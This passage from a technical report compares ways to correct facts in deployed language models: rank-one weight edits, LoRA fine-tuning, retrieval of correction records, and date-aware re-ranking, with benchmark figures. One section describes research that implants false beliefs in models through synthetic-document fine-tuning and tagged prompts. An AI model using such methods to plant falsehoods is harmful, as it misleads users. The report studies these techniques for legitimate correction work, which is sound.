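1. It runs the sentence through the model and records k*, the key that one chosen layer produces at the end of the subject, "water agency".
2. It searches for a value v* that makes the model continue with "Luis Ruiz". A penalty keeps the model's continuation of "The water agency is a" close to what it was, so that the agency does not turn into something else.
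3. It changes the layer's second matrix, W, so that k* now produces v*, while other keys produce nearly the same values as before.

Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, write the change in a form that covers both methods:

W_new = W + (1/m)(v* − Wk*)uᵀ, where u = C⁻¹k* / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

For ROME, m is 1. The term v* − Wk* is the difference between the value the layer should produce and the value it produces now. The matrix C summarises the keys that ordinary text produces, and its inverse reduces the change along directions that many other texts share. Since uᵀk* equals 1, the new matrix maps k* exactly to v*.

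For any other key k, the layer's output shifts by the same gap multiplied by uᵀk. Suppose each key has only two numbers, C is the identity matrix and k* is (1, 0). A forestry agency with the key (0.3, 0.95) would get 30% of the shift meant for the water agency, and a canteen with the key (0, 1) would get none. The weight change is a rank-one update, meaning a single column of numbers multiplied by a single row. In a 4,000 by 16,000 matrix, it can alter all 64 million entries, but the 20,000 numbers in that column and row determine the change.

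MEMIT edits many facts at once and spreads each change over several layers. The edit to each layer closes 1/m of the remaining gap, where m is the number of layers left to edit, including the current one. With five layers, the first edit closes a fifth of the gap, the second closes a quarter of what remains, and so on until the last closes the rest.

Even a single edit can damage other facts about the same subject, because the key depends on the subject and not on the fact. In "The water agency's director is" and "The water agency's head office is in", the model computes the key before it reaches the words that differ, so the new value turns up in both sentences. Wang and colleagues measured the effect on GPT-J with 1,683 facts. After a ROME edit, the model ranked the new answer above the old one 99.9% of the time. But on other attributes of the same subject, the share of cases in which it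 ranked the right answer above the newly inserted one fell from 79.7% to 11.9%. A model edited to place the Eiffel Tower in New York also tended to give New York as the tower's colour.

The edit only slightly lowered the model's score on facts about other subjects when they were tested in isolation, from 82.4% to 79.5%. When the edited statement appeared earlier in the prompt, the score fell from 62.0% to 30.4%. This is a problem in conversations, where a user might discuss the water agency and then ask about the forestry agency. Wang and colleagues found that attention, the mechanism that passes information between tokens, caused the errors by drawing too heavily on the edited subject. Penalizing this shift in attention reversed much of the drop and lowered edit success by only 0.19%.

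### WISE and low-rank fine-tuning

WISE (2024) leaves the original matrix unchanged and writes corrections into a separate set of weights, the side memory. For each question, a router selects either the original weights or the side memory. WISE therefore has the same scope problem as SERAC's classifier, but inside the model.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute. It freezes W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the layer computes with W + BA. At rank 4, B has four columns and A has four rows. For the 4,000-by-16,000 matrix above, that leaves 80,000 numbers to train instead of 64 million. Unlike ROME, LoRA doesn't search for where a fact is stored. It trains the model on questions with their right answers until the model gives those answers.

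Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, combined LoRA with merging, which averages the weights before and after each round of training. If training changes the weights from W to W + D, a mix of 75% old and 25% new gives

0.75W + 0.25(W + D) = W + 0.25D

so each round adds only a quarter of its change. The model learns each batch less thoroughly but forgets less of the earlier ones. An equal mix learned faster at first and then deteriorated. More capacity did not help either: at rank 64, training was unstable and ruined one of the five models, Mistral 7B.

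### Weight edits under realistic conditions

Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) showed in *The Mirage of Model Editing* that lenient tests accounted for much of the near-perfect success that papers had reported for weight edits for years. They assembled QAEdit, a set of 19,249 questions from three existing collections, and corrected each model only on questions that it had answered wrongly. On Llama 2 7B, six editing methods averaged about 97% under the usual scoring, but 38.5% when the edited model had to write its own answers.

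The usual scoring gives the model help that no user could give. It feeds in the right answer token by token and checks each next prediction, so a model that misses "Luis" still receives "Luis" before it has to predict "Ruiz". It also cuts the output off at the length of the right answer. Yang and colleagues removed these aids one at a time for ROME on Llama 3 8B:

- With all the aids in place, success was 98.5%.
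- When the model had to build on its own output, it was 96.7%.
- When another model judged the answer as a whole, it was 95.4%.
- When the model also had to decide for itself where to stop, it was 47.8%.

Most of the loss came from the last change. Edited models often gave the right answer and then repeated it or added something irrelevant or false. One model named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first winner of the Nobel Prize in Physics and then wrote his name again and again.

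Corrections to a deployed model also accumulate. The table gives results on Llama 2 7B for single edits, each made on a fresh copy of the model, and for 1,000 edits made one after another.

| Method | One edit, usual scoring | One edit, written answers | 1,000 edits, written answers | Locality after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M (restricted fine-tuning) | 100% | 61.1% | 53.1% | 7.2% |
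| ROME | 95.5% | 58.5% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| MEMIT | 92.9% | 55.2% | 0.2% | 0% |
| MEND | 94.2% | 33.3% | 0% | 0% |
| WISE | 99.8% | 21.6% | 19.5% | 18.4% |
| GRACE | 98.3% | 1.2% | 1.5% | 100% |

Across all methods and three models, only 9.3% of the 1,000 corrections worked at the end. FT-M kept about half of its corrections on Llama 2 but destroyed nearly all the unrelated answers. GRACE preserved unrelated answers but lost corrections. On Llama 3 8B, putting a task instruction before the question cut GRACE's success from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with the other aids in place. Any text before the question can move the question out of reach of GRACE's stored key, which may help explain why Singh found that GRACE failed even on the original wording of its corrections.

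### Half a million corrections

A widely used assistant might need far more than 1,000 corrections. To test methods at that scale, Thede and colleagues built WikiBigEdit from Wikidata, a public database that stores facts as triples. They compared successive snapshots from February to July 2024 and turned the differences into 506,035 question-answer pairs, in eight batches. Some of these facts were additions, so they had no old answer to replace. Language models then wrote two more versions of each question, a rewording and one in the voice of a character such as a pirate or a detective. The benchmark also includes questions about similar facts whose answers should have stayed the same.

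For retrieval, the researchers stored each question with its answer and used the question's embedding as the key. The software placed the two nearest entries in front of the user's question. They tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B, Gemma 7B and xGen 7B. These are the averages for Llama 3 8B over the eight batches:

| Method | Stored questions | Rewordings | Persona-style questions | Similar facts |
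|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 46.9% | 44.3% | 40.1% | 46.9% |
| LoRA | 62.8% | 56.3% | 46.7% | 46.0% |
| LoRA with merging | 64.8% | 59.8% | 55.7% | 58.2% |
| Retrieval | 99.2% | 86.2% | 74.6% | 56.3% |

With retrieval, all five models answered the stored questions almost perfectly. Thede and colleagues report 78.64% accuracy on reworded questions and 66.16% on persona-style questions in their main text. Their appendix gives higher averages for the individual models (82–86% and 69–75%) and does not explain the difference. Retrieval at most doubled the time needed to answer.

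ROME and MEMIT collapsed within the first few hundred updates on Llama 2 7B. MEMIT did not collapse when the researchers applied 10,000 edits in a single batch, but the model then did worse on questions about the edited facts than it had before. An operator who has to correct errors as they are found could not wait for such a batch. WISE matched retrieval for fewer than 500 edits and fell to the model's pre-edit accuracy within 10,000. Plain LoRA's performance held up for about 100,000 updates and then declined. LoRA with merging did better after that point and showed little forgetting.

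The absolute scores need some caution because the uncorrected models already scored between 41% and 50% on the stored questions, although Thede and colleagues list 82% of the questions as unsolved. The scoring probably gave credit for partly right answers. The last column also measures accuracy, not locality in the strict sense. Retrieval raised it, perhaps because the retrieved pairs showed the model what form of answer to give.

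The setting also favoured retrieval because the memory held only corrections, so no retrieved text could support an outdated answer. An assistant that also searches news archives or an organisation's files would find documents that still name Ana Chen. Even without outdated documents, retrieval got worse at reworded questions from earlier batches as later batches added similar entries to the memory. Accuracy on multi-hop questions hardly improved. WikiBigEdit is strong evidence that a model can take in a huge number of corrections through retrieval, but it doesn't test retrieval when the memory also holds outdated documents.

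### Editors from 2026

Newer editors have largely overcome the early collapse. UltraEdit and RLEdit, both from 2025, withstand 20,000 edits on Llama 3 8B. For each edit, both methods calculate how the layer's output should move, then subtract the running average of all such movements so far and divide by their running standard deviation. *More Edits, More Stable* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the editors' stability to this step, without which performance collapsed immediately.

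Ma and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, this normalisation limits the size of updates and makes them increasingly perpendicular to one another. In the two-number example, perpendicular keys received none of each other's shift. Early edits also helped later ones by improving the method's estimates of the average and the spread. The researchers' own editor, StableEdit, therefore starts with some warm-up edits.

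*Generalizable Lifelong Model Editing via Preference Optimization* (Jung, Son and Lim, 2026) describes GLIME, a method that addresses the criticism about written answers. While learning a new fact, the model also rehearses a few earlier edits and trains on general examples of better and worse replies, which help it keep writing normally. GLIME also removes from each update any component that lies along the directions of past updates. After a long run of edits, Llama 3.1 8B wrote the right answer to 83.0% of the corrected questions and 80.0% of the reworded ones. AlphaEdit, a strong earlier method, scored 60.4% and 51.4%, and WISE scored 19.3% and 14.7%. But GLIME's locality was only 37.9% on this set and 13.3% on another, and an operator who needs to change one director's name could hardly accept that much damage elsewhere.

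Other recent results are mixed too. *HiEdit* (2026) chooses different layers for different facts and reports successful updates after 20,000 edits, but its sample answers still run on. Asked which state Marblehead Harbor is in, the edited model wrote "Massachusetts" and then added sentences about other places on the coast. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* (2026) tests RoSE, an editor designed for several corrections to the same subject. On Llama 3.1 8B, RoSE's overall score dropped from 67.3% after 20 edits to 59.2% after 40.

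Weight edits can also fail on reversed questions. An update keyed to an agency may not change the answer to "Which agency does Luis Ruiz run?", because the question starts from Ruiz. Guo and colleagues report that published editors for ordinary left-to-right language models gain less than three percentage points on such questions. Their own editor raised the share answered correctly from 22.4% to 63.2% for LLaDA 8B and from 20.3% to 83.6% for Dream 7B. Both are diffusion models, which fill in hidden words using the text on either side, so an operator whose assistant runs on a left-to-right model cannot adopt the method as it is.

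### Questions about the past

Correcting the present can spoil answers about the past. Liu, Cao and Li (2026), in *RAG or Learning?*, collected 513 dated facts from January 2024 to October 2025, on subjects such as company leadership and sports transfers. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o, all with knowledge cutoffs in 2023. The questions fell into five groups:

- **Past:** 111 questions about events before 2024.
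- **One date:** 513 questions that a single dated fact answers.
- **Several dates:** 218 questions that need more than one fact about the same subject.
- **Several subjects:** 59 questions that combine facts about different subjects.
- **Common sense:** 817 multiple-choice questions that have nothing to do with the new facts.

The results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percent, were as follows.

| Method | Past | One date | Several dates | Several subjects | Common sense |
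|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 45.95 | 11.31 | 1.38 | 1.69 | 45.53 |
| ROME | 10.81 | 2.92 | 0.92 | 0.00 | 44.92 |
| MEMIT | 25.23 | 7.99 | 1.38 | 0.00 | 42.59 |
| WISE | 46.85 | 11.11 | 1.83 | 1.69 | 46.51 |
| LoRA | 35.14 | 71.15 | 4.13 | 10.17 | 40.27 |
| Plain retrieval | 10.81 | 80.31 | 39.91 | 16.95 | 45.41 |
| Repeated retrieval | 6.31 | 64.52 | 47.25 | 32.20 | 47.98 |
| Chronos | 50.45 | 92.40 | 63.76 | 61.02 | 50.55 |

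Plain retrieval raised accuracy on questions about one date from 11.31% to 80.31%, but it cut accuracy on questions about the past from 45.95% (51 of 111 correct) to 10.81% (12 of 111). Accuracy on questions about the past also fell for GPT-4o, a stronger model, from 61.26% to 9.91%, and for Claude 3 Haiku from 55.86% to 27.03%.

This is the kind of locality failure that the question "Who was director in 2024?" is meant to catch. The model stopped giving many old answers that its weights held, probably because the store contained nothing from before 2024 and the prompt restricted the model to the retrieved facts. If the water agency's assistant had the same restriction and its record said only that Luis Ruiz is the director, a question about 2024 would retrieve that record, and the model could not use what its weights hold about Ana Chen. It could then name Ruiz or decline to answer, and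 both would be wrong.

Liu and colleagues' system, Chronos, supports this explanation. It takes dates into account when searching, asks the model to recall relevant earlier events, and adds those events to a timeline with the retrieved facts. With GPT-4o, removing the recall step cut accuracy on past questions from 63.96% to 6.31%, while accuracy on one-date questions rose slightly. Most of the loss therefore seems avoidable. The operator can let the model use its own knowledge for periods the record does not cover, or add Chen's term of office to the record.

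Weight edits brought less benefit to offset their side effects. ROME lost as many past answers as plain retrieval did, and it also got worse on current questions. WISE did little harm because it changed little. After edits giving the world's richest person on five different dates, it answered "Elon Musk" for all five and was right about two. LoRA was the only weight-based method that learned the new facts, but it lost about a quarter of its accuracy on past questions and some of its common sense.

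### What the weights do better

A fact stored in the weights, unlike a retrieved one, takes up no space in the context and remains available when a user turns search off or runs the model offline. The model can also use it in tasks that don't ask about it directly. For example, if a user asks for a seating plan for a conference of utility directors, a search based on that request may never find the record about Ruiz, but a model that has learned the fact could still use it.

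In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.3 70B false facts through a persuasive system prompt, weight edits with AlphaEdit, or synthetic-document fine-tuning. The last method trains the model on tens of thousands of invented articles, textbook passages and other texts that treat the fact as true. One false fact was that cakes bake at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, explain safety rules in bakery kitchens and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, then checked which temperature its answers reflected.

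Both the prompt and the synthetic documents changed the model's behaviour on these indirect tasks, but AlphaEdit mostly did not. The prompted model often gave up the fact when another model argued against it over four turns, or when an instruction told the model to reason from first principles. The fine-tuned model usually defended the fact in these cases, except when it was absurd, such as a new law of gravity.

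This suggests that a user who insists that Chen is still the director might talk a deployed assistant out of a retrieved correction more easily than out of a trained one. The inference is uncertain because every fact in the study was false. A model is right to abandon a falsehood under scrutiny, whereas a true correction has evidence to support it. A model that defends Ruiz's appointment in an argument could also be harder to correct again when he leaves. The prompt was present in every test, so the results show how a model uses a correction after a search has found it, not how often the search would succeed.

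Fine-tuning on synthetic documents requires a lot of training. Slocum and colleagues used 40,000 of them for each fact, mixed with 40,000 ordinary web texts. Without the web texts and a special marker at the start of each document, the model tended to bring up the fact when asked unrelated questions. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, point out that every new set of facts requires another training run, and found that such training weakens a model's ability to tell real things from invented ones.

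Their alternative combines training with a prompt. They trained Qwen3 8B once on documents about thousands of facts, each document preceded by its fact in a special tag, aiming for a model that would treat any new fact in the tag as its own knowledge. For facts outside the training set, the share of answers that relied on the fact without mentioning the tag rose from 9% to 86%. The new model kept most of its ability to tell what is real, but it backed down when challenged more often than a model trained on the single fact. The 9% figure overstates the need for this training in corrections, because the original model often followed the tagged fact but its answers didn't count if they mentioned the tag. An operator correcting a public assistant would usually welcome an answer that cites its source.

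### Cost, reversal and upgrades

Practical differences may determine the choice before accuracy is compared. A weight edit requires access to the weights, so an operator who rents a model through a company's API cannot use ROME or MEMIT. Retrieval works with any model that accepts text, but it takes more computation per answer because the model has to process more text. In Thede and colleagues' tests, placing 100 entries in the context instead of one tripled the processing time, while LoRA added almost no time.

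Undoing a correction is easiest with retrieval, because deleting the record removes its influence on later conversations. An operator who has saved a rank-one update can subtract it from the matrix, but any later edits were computed with that update in place and may no longer work as intended. Removing a LoRA adapter that has been kept separate also removes every other fact trained into it. Once the adapter has been merged, the only safe way to undo the correction is to restore a saved copy of the old weights.

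Upgrading to a new model discards all changes to the old weights. The operator has to recalculate each edit or repeat the fine-tuning, although the training documents can be reused. Correction records carry over unchanged, but the operator still needs to review them, because the new model may already answer correctly about Ruiz or may respond differently to the record's wording.

| | Retrieval | Weight edits | Fine-tuning |
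|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99% on stored questions and 86% on rewordings with Llama 3 8B on WikiBigEdit, with no rival documents | Often right after one edit; ROME and MEMIT fail after a few hundred, while 2026 editors last much longer | 65% on stored questions with LoRA and merging in the same test; synthetic documents instil single facts firmly |
| Side effects | Wrong answers about the past if the model may use only the records | Errors about the same subject after one edit; widespread damage after many | Gradual forgetting; a weaker sense of what is real after training on synthetic documents |
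| Cost per answer | Up to double the processing time on WikiBigEdit | None for ROME and MEMIT; a routing step for WISE | Almost none |
| Reversibility | Delete the record | Subtract a saved update, with some risk to later edits | Remove the whole adapter or restore old weights |
| Auditability | Anyone can read the record and see when it reached the context | A log lists the intended edits, but only testing reveals their effects | The training texts are readable, but only testing reveals what the model learned |
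| Survival of a model upgrade | Records carry over and need retesting | Edits must be calculated again | Training must be repeated |

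## How a correction competes with other documents for retrieval

The memory in the WikiBigEdit tests held only corrections. In most assistants, a correction also has to compete for a place in the top-k with rival documents, which are texts in the searched collection that support the wrong or outdated answer. For the water agency, these might be press releases, annual reports and news stories that name Ana Chen.

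### Why similarity cannot tell the old claim from the new one

Suppose a collection contains the sentences "Ana Chen is the director of the water agency" and "Luis Ruiz is the director of the water agency", and a user asks "Who is the director of the water agency?" The question mentions neither name. BM25 gives both sentences the same score because they contain the same words from the question and are equally long. An embedding search will rarely produce an exact tie, but the gap depends on how the network represents the two names, not on who holds the post.

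Extra detail can even make the correction rank below the old sentence. The fuller record, "Luis Ruiz has been director of the water agency since March 2026; Ana Chen held the post before", has 18 words, twice as many as the old sentence. In a collection of short records that average 18 words, with common BM25 settings (k = 1.2 and b = 0.75), each matching word contributes 0.57 of its maximum score in the old sentence and 0.45 in the correction, so the old sentence scores roughly a quarter higher.

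In *Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (2026), Neeraj Yadav, whose company sells memory software, measured how close the embeddings of old and new facts are. The study used 98 pairs of facts, each labelled by how the second fact related to the first.

| Relation to the original fact | Pairs | Average similarity | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contradicts it | 22 | 0.812 | 0.534–1.000 |
| Duplicates it | 32 | 0.800 | 0.489–1.000 |
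| Overlaps enough to merge | 22 | 0.938 | 0.884–0.986 |
| New | 22 | 0.477 | 0.408–0.615 |

Contradictions were on average slightly closer to the original than duplicates were, by 0.012. Yadav's explanation is that changing one value, such as a port number from 8000 to 8080, alters a sentence less than rewording it does. With so few pairs and such wide ranges, this difference doesn't establish that contradictions tend to be closer, but it suggests that they are not noticeably further away.

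Yadav also reports an AUROC of 0.59, which is the probability that a randomly chosen duplicate pair has a higher similarity than a randomly chosen pair of another kind. Chance is 0.5 and perfect separation is 1. The paper's abstract describes the figure as comparing contradictions with duplicates, but the calculation compared duplicates with all the other pairs. The averages in the table are therefore more direct evidence of how contradictions and duplicates differ.

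Software that deletes near-duplicates above a similarity threshold could delete a correction as a copy of the error. In Yadav's test, a threshold of 0.90 flagged 35 pairs, of which only 10 were duplicates. A threshold of 0.98 flagged 15 pairs, including 10 duplicates, and no threshold did better. Yadav's system, MemStrata, uses a fixed rule instead of similarity to retire old facts.

The calibration measures how similar facts are to each other, not how similar a question is to each fact, which is what a search measures. Two records with a similarity of 0.812 can differ in their similarity to some question by as much as √(2 − 2 × 0.812), or about 0.61. A question that names Ruiz might well separate them. The question about who the director is does little to distinguish them, because they differ mainly in names that it leaves out.

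### How rivals fill the top-k

Suppose the software passes the five highest-scoring texts to the model and the correction scores 0.81. If five old passages score higher, whether at 0.82 or 0.95, the software leaves the correction out, and the model reads five texts that name Chen and none that names Ruiz. If only four old passages scored higher, the correction would be the fifth text.

Widely repeated errors are the hardest to dislodge. Let n be the number of passages that name Chen, and p the chance that any one of them outscores the correction. If those chances are independent, the correction reaches the context whenever at most four passages outscore it, which happens with probability

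P = Σ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to 4

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i passages out of n.

| Passages that name Chen | Correction retrieved if p = 0.2 | Correction retrieved if p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 99.97% | 96.9% |
| 10 | 96.7% | 37.7% |
| 20 | 63.0% | 0.6% |
| 50 | 1.8% | under 0.1% |

A correction that outranks any single competing passage 80% of the time will still almost always miss the top five when it competes with fifty differently worded passages. Fifty exact copies would keep it out only 20% of the time, because identical passages get identical scores and either all outrank the correction or all fall below it. Software can also safely remove exact copies before it picks the top five. A press release that fifty outlets rewrote in their own words is therefore more likely to displace the correction than one that they all reprinted.

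The problem gets worse as the collection grows. *With Argus Eyes* (2026) cites earlier findings that embedding searches return more false positives in larger collections and deteriorate faster than word-based searches. A correction that ranks first when the operator installs it may drop out of the results a year later, even if nobody has edited it. The paper also found that standard retrievers have blind spots for particular people and organisations, which simple tests can predict. An operator could check whether the water agency falls into a blind spot before blaming the record's wording.

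Passing more texts to the model would let it see the correction. If ten competing passages rank higher, the operator has to retrieve the top eleven, and the model then reads ten passages that support Chen and one that supports Ruiz.

### What embedding searches favour

The wording of a record affects its rank, and controlled experiments show which features help. Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse of Dense Retrievers*, built pairs of texts from Wikipedia articles so that the two differed in one respect, then checked which text the retriever scored higher. Each test used 250 questions. Most of the retrievers, including Contriever and Dragon+, were small models. Four preferences emerged:

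- **Short texts.** A sentence that answered the question scored higher alone than when the rest of the article followed it.
- **Early mentions.** The same sentence scored highest at the beginning of a text.
- **Literal matches.** A text scored higher when it used the same form of a name as the question, such as "US" for "US" instead of "United States".
- **Repetition.** Further mentions of the subject raised the score even when they added nothing to the answer, although this effect was weaker than the other three.

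Most of the retrievers also ranked a text that contained the answer above a similar text that did not. This does not help a correction outrank the old claim, because both name a director.

Every retriever did poorly when Fayyaz and colleagues combined these biases in one test. They wrote a decoy that repeated the subject's name twice and then mentioned it in a sentence that did not answer the question. The competing text had the answer in the middle of eight unrelated sentences. ReasonIR-8B, the best of the models, ranked the text with the answer higher in only 8.0% of pairs, and Contriever did so in 0.4%. When they added a false answer to the decoy, the retrievers ranked the decoy higher every time.

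The test was deliberately harsh, since few real documents surround their answer with material from an unrelated article. But a headline such as "Water agency director Ana Chen opens new treatment plant" resembles the decoy because it is short, starts with the subject and gives the wrong name. A correction at the bottom of a long page about the agency's history would compete poorly with it for retrieval.

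Later work confirms that the position of evidence within a document matters. *PosIR* (2026), a benchmark that separates the effects of position and length, found position bias in embedding models across languages, and the bias grew as documents got longer. Most models favoured the beginning, but NV-Embed-v2 favoured the end. In *SAGE* (2026), BM25 consistently beat embedding models built on language models on documents that averaged about 13,400 tokens and had evidence scattered through them. Embeddings had done better on another benchmark, BrowseComp-Plus, where the answers to 86.5% of the questions appeared in the first 512 tokens of a relevant document.

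Newspapers often print a correction as a note at the end of the original article, which is close to the worst place for retrieval. The note comes late in a long text, and if the software splits the article into chunks, the uncorrected opening becomes a separate chunk that competes with the note. A separate record that opens with the agency's name and the post avoids both problems.

Short records also use the context better. *Dense X Retrieval* (2023) divided Wikipedia into single statements, sentences and passages, and compared how often the answer appeared within a fixed number of retrieved words. Single statements did best, especially within the first 100 to 200 words, which hold about ten statements but only two passages. Archive documents gain the same advantage if the operator splits them into single statements too. "Ana Chen is the director of the water agency" then becomes as short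 and prominent as the record about Ruiz.

Literal matching is a reason to include the names that users type. If people call the agency by its initials, the record or one of its keys should contain them. Repeating the agency's name several times might raise the score a little more, but that gain is less certain, and the repetition makes the record clumsier to read.

### "No longer the director"

Search software handles corrections badly when they are written as denials, such as "Ana Chen is no longer the director of the water agency".

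The benchmark *NevIR* (2023) tests this with pairs of documents that differ only in a negation, such as whether a box is locked or unlocked. Each document has its own question, and a retriever passes only if it ranks the right document first for both questions. Random ranking would pass 25% of the time. A retriever that ignores the negation ranks the same document first both times and fails, so it can score below chance. In the original tests, cross-encoders did slightly better than chance and every other kind of retriever did worse.

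Van den Elsen, Barkhof and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducing NevIR*, repeated the experiment with newer models. These are some of their results on the 1,380 test pairs:

| Method | Model | Pairs ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Word matching | TF-IDF | 2.0% |
| Embeddings | OpenAI text-embedding-3-large | 22.6% |
| Embeddings | GritLM-7B | 39.0% |
| Cross-encoder | jina-reranker-v2 | 65.2% |
| Language model as re-ranker | GPT-4o | 70.1% |
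| Language model as re-ranker | o3-mini | 77.3% |

Stronger language models released since then would probably do better still, but like any re-ranker, they cannot recover a record that other documents have already crowded out of the search results.

A record that only denies the old claim will probably rank close to that claim. It then takes up a place in the context without naming the current director, and a later component that overlooks "no longer" may count it as support for Chen. The record should therefore begin by naming the current director and then mention Chen, with dates. Including her name helps the search match questions such as "Is Ana Chen still in charge?"

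Training the retriever on negations is a riskier fix. Van den Elsen and colleagues fine-tuned an embedding model on the NevIR training pairs and raised its score from 11.1% to 50.1%. But the model got worse at ordinary searches and sometimes returned pages about other famous people instead of the person named in the question, which would be a serious problem for an operator correcting facts about named people. The researchers limited the damage by choosing the version that did best on negation and ordinary search together, which lowered the NevIR score by only about one point. The improvement on negation did not carry over to another negation benchmark, except in a cross-encoder.

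### What one embedding can represent

Other difficulties come from using a single embedding for a whole text. Weller, Boratko and colleagues (2025), in *On the Theoretical Limitations of Embedding-Based Retrieval*, asked how many numbers an embedding needs if a search is to be able to return any combination of texts. Suppose a collection has n texts. For every possible set of k texts, there should be some question that ranks exactly those texts on top, each with a similarity at least 2γ above that of any other text. The number of entries d in each embedding must then satisfy

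d ≥ log C(n, k) / log(1 + 1/γ)

where C(n, k) is the number of different sets of k texts. The proof relies on the fact that questions calling for different sets must have embeddings at least 2γ apart. Spheres of radius γ around them therefore do not overlap, and only a limited number of such spheres fit into d dimensions.

For a million texts and γ = 0.1, the formula gives a minimum of 27 entries for a top-5, 425 for a top-100 and 3,296 for a top-1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 entries, and even the small model mentioned earlier produces 384, so the bound doesn't explain why a correction would miss a top-5. But embeddings need more entries in practice than the minimum. When Weller and colleagues adjusted the numbers directly to fit every pair from 100 texts, they needed more than 18 entries, while the formula gives 4.

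They also built a test, LIMIT, from 50,000 short profiles of invented people. Each profile lists fewer than 50 things the person likes, and each question, such as "Who likes apples?", has two right answers. Leading embedding models struggled to get even 20% of the right profiles into the top 100, while BM25 came close to a perfect score. On a version with only 46 profiles, the best embedding model put fewer than 60% of the right profiles in the top two. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given all 46 profiles to read, answered all 1,000 questions correctly.

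Researchers disagree about why retrieval models fail on LIMIT. *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?* (2026) proves that the best achievable embeddings need a dimension that grows only with the logarithm of the collection's size. Twelve dimensions are enough to represent the small version of LIMIT, but real models with far larger embeddings still fail on it. *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard* (2026) shows that retrievers also perform well below the geometric limit on realistic benchmarks, and it cites studies that attribute the LIMIT results to poor learning and to crowding by irrelevant documents.

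Whatever the cause, each correction should have its own record. A page that lists fifty corrections resembles a LIMIT profile with its dozens of unrelated likes, and the retriever may miss the page when a question is about only one of them.

Combining BM25 with embeddings is also sensible, since they fail in different ways. When Weller and colleagues replaced the items in the small set of profiles with synonyms, such as "spectacles" for "glasses", BM25's score fell by more than 89% and a Qwen3 embedding model's by 38.9%. Another option is to store several embeddings per text. Agarwal, Agrawal and colleagues (2026) found in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors* that these models consistently beat single-embedding models on their benchmark and gained much more from fine-tuning. If documents name different directors, none of these methods determines which one is current.

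### Adding dates to the score

A search can take account of age if its texts have dates. Chronos, the system by Liu and colleagues that did well on questions about the past, first asks the model to split each question into a topic and a period, because embeddings represent dates poorly. It then scores each stored fact as

score = α × similarity + (1 − α) × exp(−Δ/τ)

where Δ is the number of days between the fact's date and the period the question asks about, or zero if the date falls within that period. The constant α sets the weight of similarity against time, and τ sets how fast the time bonus fades. The researchers used α = 0.75 and τ = 180 days. The table uses α = 0.7 and a question about today.

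| Text | Similarity | Δ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction, dated today | 0.81 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.81 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.867 |
| Rival, 360 days old | 0.84 | 360 | 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 0.135 = 0.629 |
| Same rival, republished today | 0.84 | 0 | 0.7 × 0.84 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.888 |

The new correction ranks well above the old competing page, even though it is less similar to the query. But if a website republishes the old page with a new date, that page ranks above the correction. Any process that updates a page's date without checking its content, such as moving a site to new software, could have this effect.

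The formula also ranks the right document first for the question about 2024. The correction, dated 1 March 2026, is 425 days from the end of 2024, so with a similarity of 0.81 it scores 0.595. A 2024 page about Chen, which is the one the user needs here, has a similarity of 0.84 and scores 0.888.

The correction's bonus also fades, even though the fact stays true. If the rival is 360 days older, its advantage in similarity outweighs the correction's advantage in recency after about 452 days, or 15 months. The operator can avoid this by scoring the record on the date someone last confirmed it, or by storing the period for which the fact holds and setting Δ to zero for any question about that period.

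In Liu and colleagues' tests with GPT-4o, removing the time-aware search lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 92.0% on questions about one date and from 71.2% to 59.3% on questions that combined several subjects. The store contained only dated facts and no republished errors, so the test conditions favoured the formula.

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026), in *Stale-Document Poisoning*, tested a re-ranker against real outdated documents. They collected 317 questions from medicine, law, software and platform policy whose official answers had changed, and gave the search one current document and two outdated ones for each. The re-ranker takes the four best matches and scores each as

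0.5 × similarity + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text explicitly mentions replacing something

where recency runs from 0 for the oldest year in the collection to 1 for the newest. The table gives the rate at which outdated documents led to wrong answers, first with plain embedding search and then with the re-ranker.

| Questions and model | Accurate dates | No dates |
|---|---|---|
| Law, Qwen2.5 7B | 64.0% → 54.0% | 67.0% → 66.0% |
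| Law, GPT-4o | 70.0% → 61.0% | 75.0% → 71.0% |
| Medicine, Qwen2.5 7B | 60.9% → 56.3% | 59.8% → 57.5% |
| Medicine, GPT-4o | 62.1% → 52.9% | 49.4% → 50.6% |

Accurate dates reduced the harm by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points, and three of the four reductions were statistically significant. Without dates, the gains were small, and one result got slightly worse. With wrong dates, the re-ranker never selected the current document in any of the four fields, so it did worse than a search that ignored dates.

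More than half of the answers were still wrong in every case with accurate dates. The way the formula measures recency may partly explain this. In a collection that spans 40 years, a document two years newer than a competing one gains only 0.5 × 2/40 = 0.025, which a small difference in similarity can cancel. In a simpler trial, Ahmed and colleagues applied a plain recency rule to current documents with correct dates and eliminated the harm for both GPT-4o and a Claude model. That trial shows how much good dates could achieve, but the researchers do not treat it as a realistic estimate.

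### Giving the correction priority

An operator can also favour corrections directly, whatever their dates. The effects of the four methods below are inferred from how ranking works, whereas the re-ranker was tested against outdated competing documents.

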